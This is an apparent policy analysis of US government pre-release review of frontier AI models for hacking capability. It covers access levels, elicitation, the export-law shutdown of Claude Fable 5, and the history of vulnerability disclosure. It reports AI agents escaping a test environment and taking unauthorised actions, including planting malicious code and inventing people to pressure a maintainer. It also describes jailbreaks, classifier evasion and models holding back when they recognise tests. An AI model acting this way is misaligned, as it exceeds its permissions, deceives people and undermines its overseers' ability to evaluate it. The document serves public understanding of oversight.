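The Congressional Research Service said a voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers refuse to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for technical work such as building the benchmark.

Another gap is that a review tied to release would probably come too late to prevent an accident during internal testing. In July, OpenAI was testing models internally on an exercise in which an AI agent tries to find and exploit software flaws. An agent escaped the test environment and, by Aspen Digital's account, spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Developers can approach the government while a model is still under development, but they don't have to,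 and officials prefer to see models that are nearly finished.

The threshold is also hard to apply because a model's hacking ability depends partly on its harness, the surrounding software that lets it run code, open files and keep track of its work. Aspen Digital describes how Niels Provos used a harness with older, commercially available Claude models to replicate findings from Mythos. The same model might fall below the NSA's threshold in March and exceed it in June because somebody has written a better harness. The public text of section 3 has no provision for retesting models.

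The largest gap is open-weight models. According to Axios, the framework explicitly places no restrictions on them once they are released. An American company could apparently avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, even though it could not take them back if the model proved dangerous. Officials told the industry in August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

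That extension would still have little effect on Chinese developers, who make many of the best open models and have no reason to seek the US government's favour. The framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The administration had considered other measures, including trade restrictions and a public warning against using Chinese models. Those measures might lead American businesses to use the models less, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading one.

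### Testing after release

Once an open-weight model is public, government testers can examine it without the developer's cooperation. They can download the weights and run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't watch. In mid-July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the country's largest open-weight model to that date. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested its hacking ability. Aspen Digital reports that in preliminary tests it performed well below the newest frontier models but better than GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, released in June.

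The British institute judged GLM-5.2 to be only four to seven months behind the frontier. If that lag holds, an ability that the NSA first sees in a closed American model will appear within about half a year in a model anyone can download. An early review can give trusted partners that much of a head start, but many flaws could still be unpatched when it ends.

Kimi K3 ranks below the frontier, but a researcher had already used it to find new vulnerabilities by the time Aspen Digital wrote about it. If a closed model gets a worrying test result after release, its developer can still respond, for example by adding safeguards or cutting off some customers. Moonshot can publish a safer version of Kimi K3, but it can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

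## What access does a review need?

Anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it however they like. With a closed model such as the hypothetical Heron, government testers can use only what the developer gives them, which could range from a customer account to a full copy of the weights. Deeper access lets testers answer harder questions, but it puts more of the developer's secrets at risk. It can also let testers hide their work from the developer, which matters to an agency with a classified benchmark.

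### The product with its safeguards on

With the most limited access, testers use the same product as customers, running on the developer's computers. Its safeguards include training to refuse dangerous requests and classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. Testers can learn whether Heron would help a stranger break into the hospital appointment system and whether an outsider could hijack Heron.

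In 2025, CAISI found a hijacking problem of this kind in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers first thought that other protections made the flaws useless. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

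A tester with only a customer account could not reliably judge how well the underlying model can hack, because the public product would refuse most forbidden requests. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick GPT-6 Astra into giving forbidden hacking help, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testing a model through the developer's servers reveals few of the developer's secrets but can expose the tester's, because the developer receives every request. If the NSA based a test question on a vulnerability it had never disclosed, the developer's logs would contain the vulnerability.

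### A version with fewer safeguards

To measure hacking ability directly, testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" one, which lacks the usual training against harmful requests, and switch off the classifiers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased.

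Testers learn more if they can compare versions of a model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes a range of models, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Without the fully safeguarded version, they would know what the model can do but not how much of that ability an ordinary customer could use.

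The developer now has to trust the testers with a hacking tool that won't refuse their requests. Those requests still go through the developer's servers, so the NSA's secret test questions are no better protected than before.

### The model's reasoning and the developer's own results

If Heron fails to break into a test server, it may have missed the flaw, found it but run out of time, or recognised the test and held back. The model's written reasoning can help testers tell which happened, though it may be incomplete.

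The developer's internal results help too, if testers get enough detail. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions one case in which OpenAI told the outside evaluator METR only that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own. Full transcripts would have let METR check how OpenAI ran its tests, including whether the safeguards were on.

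The British institute had unusually deep access when it tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse between May and August 2025. It could read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to product fixes and better monitoring. Anthropic gave government testers its classifiers' scores during testing so they could adjust their attacks. The testers got past early classifiers with hidden instructions and disguised requests, and one finding led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards rather than fix a single flaw.

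Real attackers don't get this help. By the end of the work with OpenAI, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that beat the whole system, and set off many warnings along the way. The published details also come from the companies. NIST and the AI Security Institute both referred readers to the companies' posts, which naturally emphasise problems the companies had dealt with.

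Sharing internal documents is risky because a list of known weaknesses in Heron's safeguards would be almost as useful to a criminal as to a tester.

### Training the model further

A developer can also let testers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples they choose. This shows whether a thief with the weights, or a customer allowed to customise the model, could easily bring out a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show. Charnock's team say fine-tuning gives a more reliable estimate of the most a model can do. But a weak result doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, since the testers may have chosen poor examples or trained for too short a time.

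At about this level, testers may also get the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. These let them estimate how it performs without generating thousands of answers, but a skilled tester can also use them to work out the model's size and parts of its design. The NSA has a further problem at this level because its best training examples would probably be its own exploits, which it could hardly upload to a company's servers.

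### The weights on government machines

Testers who have the weights on their own machines can observe and alter the model's internal calculations, retrain it however they like, and run as many copies as their hardware allows. The developer can't see the tests, so the NSA could use secret vulnerabilities in them.

Testing the weights alone doesn't show how safe the product is, because many safeguards, such as account bans, run on the developer's side. Testers without the developer's harness may also get worse results than the developer would. Sharing the weights also leaves the developer almost completely exposed, because anyone who copied them could run Heron indefinitely and the company couldn't stop them.

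*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any procedure they like on the model but can't copy its weights. The tests would still run on the developer's computers, so classified work would need a facility that both sides trusted. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, but NIST's announcement doesn't specify who holds the weights there.

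Charnock and colleagues would consider the deepest access for models that make a sudden leap in ability, or when a release depends on the result. Many covered frontier models would probably qualify. But the NSA may not need the weights to answer its first question, whether a model passes a hacking threshold. The British institute has answered similar questions with the models' safeguards switched off.

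### How a weak test makes a model look safe

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines it as finding the score a model could reach with about as much extra training, prompting and computing as a motivated bad actor would use. Testing with weak elicitation mostly underestimates what a model can do. If Heron breaks into the test server, it can do so under those conditions, but if it fails, the testers may just have given it too little time or poor tools.

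Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack three times in ten. A tester who tries once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, but the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is about 3%. Rarer successes take many more attempts to detect. Mythos's search for the old OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it, a tester who stopped after a hundred would have missed it about 90% of the time.

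The computing budget also affects what a review finds. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Britain's AI Security Institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). This made models easier to compare over time, but the institute acknowledged that the limit understated what they could do. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks and was less reliable on the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth every time too.

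The institute's harder tests are its cyber ranges, simulated networks that no model had completed before Mythos. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos also solved 73% of expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting a single weakness. No model could solve exercises at that level before April 2025. Mythos's performance on the range was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

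The institute later received a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed, in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but a reviewer who had tested only the earlier version would have wrongly concluded that the model could not complete Cooling Tower.

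DeepMind's researchers leave open how much elicitation is enough, because testers can always find some way to improve a score. They think outdoing every likely attacker is probably too cautious a standard. For the NSA, the relevant attacker may be a foreign intelligence service with its own exploit writers and the money for a great deal of computing power.

### Zero Energy

The newest British results, from 1 December 2026, show what testers can learn when safeguards are off and the task is well designed. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The range has stronger security than the earlier ones and no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute built it with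 the security firm SpecterOps over five months.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Astra models formed and tested their own theories about the network and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute said the results support OpenAI's rating of the models as "Critical" for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can earn that rating by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

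Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network during the test, so the result doesn't show whether the models could avoid being caught. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, though no passwords. Breaking in from outside would have been harder. Even so, the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which seems right for the models' ability to move through a network once they have a foothold. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less informative, since it might have succeeded with more time or better prompts.

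### What a team could do in 30 days

A tester with a finished range can get a useful answer quickly and cheaply. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November. Twelve runs would cost about $2,000 at the median price.

If the NSA had Heron for all of March with the safeguards off, its team could spend the first week checking the connection, running the classified benchmark and testing the model a dozen times on each existing range. In the second week, the team could read the failed attempts, repair the tools and repeat the tests with larger budgets. In the third, it could have Heron look for unknown flaws in real software, such as the hospital appointment system, and fine-tune the model if the developer allowed that. Specialists would need much of the last week to confirm the findings,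 repeat surprising results and write the report.

They wouldn't have time to build another Zero Energy if Heron beat everything they had. If the company delivered an improved version on 20 March, they would also have to repeat the most important tests in a hurry.

The US maximum of thirty days is roughly 21 working days, just over the minimum of 20 that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock's team. The team considers anything up to three weeks short, because testers can usually find only obvious problems in that time and have little chance to design new tests or rerun failed ones. The US maximum is reasonable by this standard, but if a developer offered only three days, the NSA would have little more than its benchmark score.

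### What the NSA means by "all"

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models and added that "we're going to take advantage of that". Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, or getting access to test the security of classified networks.

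These arrangements give the developer very different amounts of control. If the agency uses the developer's own service, the developer can see its requests and cut off its access. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. If the model runs inside a government environment, the developer might not see the requests, depending on who operates it. Using the model to test classified networks is a different case, because the model itself isn't being tested.

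Kosiba probably had more than reviews in mind. A national security directive in June ordered intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay, and Kosiba talked about human checks to keep the agency's use within surveillance law. A reviewer needs a model for only a few weeks, but an agency that wants it for daily work will try to keep it. Developers negotiating access should ask whether they are agreeing to a temporary review or to ongoing use.

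### What could leak, and what could escape

A government facility that held several companies' unreleased models would be a target for major foreign intelligence services. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could also use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several companies might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

The model under review can also take unauthorised actions. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and some of the developers' classifiers turned off. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.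 The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The activity began on 25 July, but the institute noticed it only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute has since promised tighter internet controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a test. The delay in noticing a misbehaving agent suggests that a careful thief might have had time to copy something valuable.

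Anthropic paused some outside hacking evaluations after the incident. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. Neither side has explained why, and Anthropic was limiting that model to selected US organisations anyway, but a tester that depends on voluntary access can lose it at any time.

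The White House's published order makes access to covered models subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in June that the details were still open to negotiation and advised developers to examine them before taking part. The staff limits and detailed logs reported from the August briefings would address some of the insider risk. Charnock's team also suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each tester's job requires, and testing on the developer's premises, all of which other industries already use.

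Most of these measures protect the model from unauthorized people. Only the requirement on "use" could restrict what authorized people do with it. A strict version would let the NSA run Heron only to assess it, while a looser one might let the agency use Heron for its own missions. The public doesn't know which version the framework contains.

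## Can the government stop or delay a release?

A developer that dislikes the access terms can turn down the review, since the June executive order disclaims any power to license models. But the government has other ways to stop a release. Within a month of the signing, the administration had used export law to force Anthropic to take two new models offline and had persuaded OpenAI, with only a request, to hold back a third.

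### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

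Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, meaning a way around the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first official to hear about the jailbreak, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials contacted Anthropic and cited a national security threat without giving details. They gave the company 90 minutes to pull the models or face licensing restrictions, according to Axios reporting cited in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's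 foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter would have this effect. According to Axios, Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal. Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA also lost access, which suggests that the agency hadn't planned the shutdown for its own benefit.

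Anthropic complied but called the action a misunderstanding. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both Anthropic's account and a very different one from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

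### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately require a single company to get a licence for certain exports, with immediate effect. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter rested on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a separate regulation that covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

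The regulation fits awkwardly because it concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's licence requirement covered foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export at all. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But if a Canadian programmer working in Ohio for the hospital software company asks Fable to check the company's code, the programmer receives only an answer, not the model.

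The Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible counterargument, that a foreign laboratory could ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay finds this weak, because the rules don't treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a determined engineer could reverse-engineer the source code.

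Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". Some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a hacking tool. That argument could support a ban on certain answers, but it is harder to apply to every use of the model by every foreigner, unless the safeguards are too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest.

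Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and whether it had followed the consultation and public notice steps that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

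Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said at a hearing in July that there had been no review by other departments and that "is informed" letters don't need one (S&P Global, 2026). This may be true of the regulation on military intelligence, but it doesn't settle what the act requires.

### The security experts' letter

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led a group of security specialists who asked the government to lift the restrictions. Their letter, *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, gathered more than 100 signatories, according to SC Media. It argued that any model meant to write secure code must be able to recognize insecure code. The signatories believed that other models, including a Chinese one, could repeat what Fable had done, and that withdrawing Fable therefore deprived defenders of a good tool while attackers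 still had many others.

The signatories disagreed about whether AI needs regulation, but they wanted any regulation to use scientific tests developed with industry and academia, be made democratically, be enforced fairly and openly with time to fix problems, and be no more restrictive than public safety requires. Lutnick's letter, which was secret and took effect at once, met few of these conditions.

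Anthropic later tested the central technical claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it agrees with what the outside specialists had understood. The Amazon finding looks like a weak reason for a worldwide shutdown. The government's better argument would be that someone had got past Fable's safeguards on a Mythos-class model within three days, and that the next jailbreak might be much worse.

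### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA told Anthropic that its changes weren't good enough, a US official told Axios, and the company made more changes. On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5. The remaining restrictions ended on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

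Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This claim is hard to reconcile with the official's account. If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for taking Fable offline was even weaker.

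In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. It also offered to expand officials' early access to important new models and their safeguards, provide computing power for government tests, and participate in the vulnerability clearinghouse. Anthropic was already doing some of this, but it was in a poor position to refuse because it was trying to get its main products back.

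Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler's reply suggested that the review is not really optional. He said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's route.

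### Holding back GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was nearly ready while Fable was still offline. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer, and the first group had 20 partners.

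OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions while CAISI ran more tests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had then dropped its objection to a wide release. The model came out the next day. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with officials and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

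The restriction lasted about two weeks. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's trouble began, so OpenAI may not have agreed out of fear of an export letter. But any company deciding how to answer such a request in late June could see what had happened to Anthropic.

### The reported private rejections

The government may have stopped other models without the public knowing. On 6 December VandeHei wrote in Axios that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased ones. This is one outlet's reporting, and the article doesn't name the models or give a source for the claim.

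The public may already have known about some of those models, since "pulled back" would describe Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and perhaps GPT-5.6. A private rejection would be new and more serious, because customers, Congress and the courts can't challenge a decision they don't know about. VandeHei calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking".

Little official information is available to check this against. Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, didn't disclose in August whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, Defense One reported. VandeHei's article also described a request to pause research on breaking encryption. The agency pushed back on reports of that request and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

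Companies also delay models for their own reasons. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. If a model doesn't appear when expected, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA objected, the company got worried, or the model wasn't finished.

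### Contracts and the supply-chain label

The government is also a large customer and can use its contracts to pressure a developer. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pushing four leading AI companies to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep some limits, and officials threatened to end the relationship, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic objected to terms that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

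That dispute led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which restricted the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. In June Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected the company's petition to change the designation, and litigation over it was still unresolved. Rozenshtein calls the designation, unlike the export directive, "legally dubious".

The designation doesn't prevent Anthropic from releasing a model to the public. It makes the company less attractive to any business that also sells to the military, which could cost Anthropic far more than losing the government's own contracts. The government itself seems to have made exceptions. Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) relayed the Axios report in April, though Reuters couldn't verify it. If the report is right, the NSA was using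 a model from a supplier that its own parent department called a security risk, which makes the label look more like a bargaining tool than a technical judgement.

### A label the developer can't refuse

The NSA's classified test could also be used against a developer. A company can decline the 30-day review, but the NSA director can still judge that its model is covered.

The label has no legal force of its own. Suppose the company behind Heron, the hypothetical model, refuses the review and announces a release date. Even if the NSA's director judges Heron to be covered, nothing in the order stops the launch. But Commerce officials could then cite a national security agency's opinion that the model is dangerous in an "is informed" letter. The company would have trouble answering because it couldn't see the test. Spencer Fane's lawyers expected the threshold to affect how often the government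 intervenes in this way.

Mayer Brown suggests a more open method, in which the Commerce Department could publish a control that lists the technical features it is worried about. Every developer would then know in advance which models might need a licence. This would still be a licensing system, but companies could plan for it.

### The case for keeping review voluntary

Supporters of voluntary review worry most that mandatory review would slow releases. American laboratories overtake each other every few months, and Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes how a government limit on their pace could hold them back while Chinese rivals carried on. Delay can also make software less safe, because defenders have to wait for better tools. A voluntary system can also change quickly, whereas Congress might take years to correct a badly chosen threshold.

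Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals for binding rules "regulatory capture". Large laboratories can spread the cost of audits over one family of models, but a small firm that adapts many models for different customers can't. This is a good objection to auditing every model, but a much weaker one to a rule limited to the few models whose hacking ability exceeds a high threshold.

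Another argument against letting the executive branch block releases is that it might abuse the power. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Hegseth's public celebration of the export directive against Anthropic, a company the Pentagon was already fighting in court, shows why that protection is needed. A formal power to block releases would outlast this administration, and a later one could use it against a different company.

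But the administration did block a release in June, without a statute written for that purpose. Keeping the order voluntary doesn't protect companies from executive discretion as long as officials can use export law whenever they like.

### The case for a statute

Reckless developers most need checking, but under a voluntary system they can refuse a review or offer three days of access. Careful developers will probably volunteer anyway. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups argued that companies decide how far voluntary openness goes. The coalition asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

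A statute could also protect developers from the government. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government now sets major policies in private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. A well-drafted statute would require officials to state their reasons, give the developer time to respond and apply the same test to its rivals. Had such a law existed in June, Anthropic could have argued that other public models did the same thing, and an independent reviewer would have had to respond. A badly drafted law might include none of these protections, and would give officials a firmer basis for acting than they have now.

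This seems the stronger position for the few most capable models. The government has already shown that it won't always wait for a company to volunteer, so the choice is between giving it written powers and leaving it to improvise.

### Should the NSA have a say?

Some critics would accept mandatory review but keep the NSA out of release decisions, because the agency can benefit from delay. While a powerful model stays private, the NSA may be one of the few organisations able to use it, and the makers of the hospital software can't use it to find flaws in their code. Even an honest recommendation to wait would therefore look suspicious.

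The NSA's testers still know things about foreign hackers that a civilian office doesn't, so one solution is to have the NSA report what a model can do and a civilian department decide how to respond. Something like that division already existed, since Commerce signed the June directive and CAISI helped judge the fixes, but it didn't prevent a secret order with no right of appeal. Moving the decision to a civilian department would reduce the conflict of interest, but a developer would still need published criteria and someone to appeal to.

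Members of Congress have mostly considered giving authority over AI models to civilian departments. A bipartisan House bill from July would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

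### Proposals in the autumn of 2026

The Senate draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The advocacy groups urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework that includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

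Several of the companies were asking for binding rules too. On 9 September OpenAI urged Congress to require common testing, independent assessment, incident reports and safety evaluations before deployment. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, warns that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for oversight, and Altman agreed within hours.

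PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that month that Washington was in less of a hurry. The laboratories then agreed to police themselves under another voluntary arrangement, an accord signed at the White House on 29 September.

On 30 November Amodei went further, proposing mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Under his proposal, the government could also block training or releases. Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply. VandeHei and Allen wrote that, as of 2 December, Congress had passed no new laws on the subject.

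## How does a government decide whether to keep a vulnerability secret?

US agencies were finding unfixed flaws and arguing over whether to report them long before AI models could help find them. Since 2010, the agencies have been supposed to decide together through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The government kept the VEP secret for four years, then explained it in two stages, each time under pressure from a scandal.

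### Heartbleed

In April 2014 security researchers announced a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL let a visitor's computer check that a connection was still open by sending a short message for the server to repeat. The computer also stated the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't verify it. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and get back the word followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The flaw, which became known as Heartbleed, had been in the code since 2012.

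Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to collect intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied this and said the agencies had learned of the flaw when the public did. To support the denial, it revealed that the government had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose vulnerabilities, and called the process "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". The journalist Kim Zetter tells this history in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, published in Zero Day.

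The denial made the process sound better established than it was. From 2010 to 2013, the agencies didn't follow their own rules. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that the NSA had internally reviewed the flaws it held but hadn't brought them to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates defence and foreign policy. During those years, the agency that wanted to use the flaws also decided whether to keep them secret.

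### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The first batch included attacks on network equipment made by Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, concluded from interviews and official statements that the NSA "almost certainly should have disclosed" the flaws these attacks exploited to the three companies. He also thought critics had exaggerated the size of the government's collection, which he estimated at dozens of zero-days rather than hundreds or thousands.

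In April 2017 the group published EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It let an attacker run code on another machine over a network without a password. On 12 May, ransomware called WannaCry used EternalBlue to copy itself from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file. It encrypted the files it found and displayed a demand for payment. WannaCry reached more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, according to The Washington Times (2017). The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

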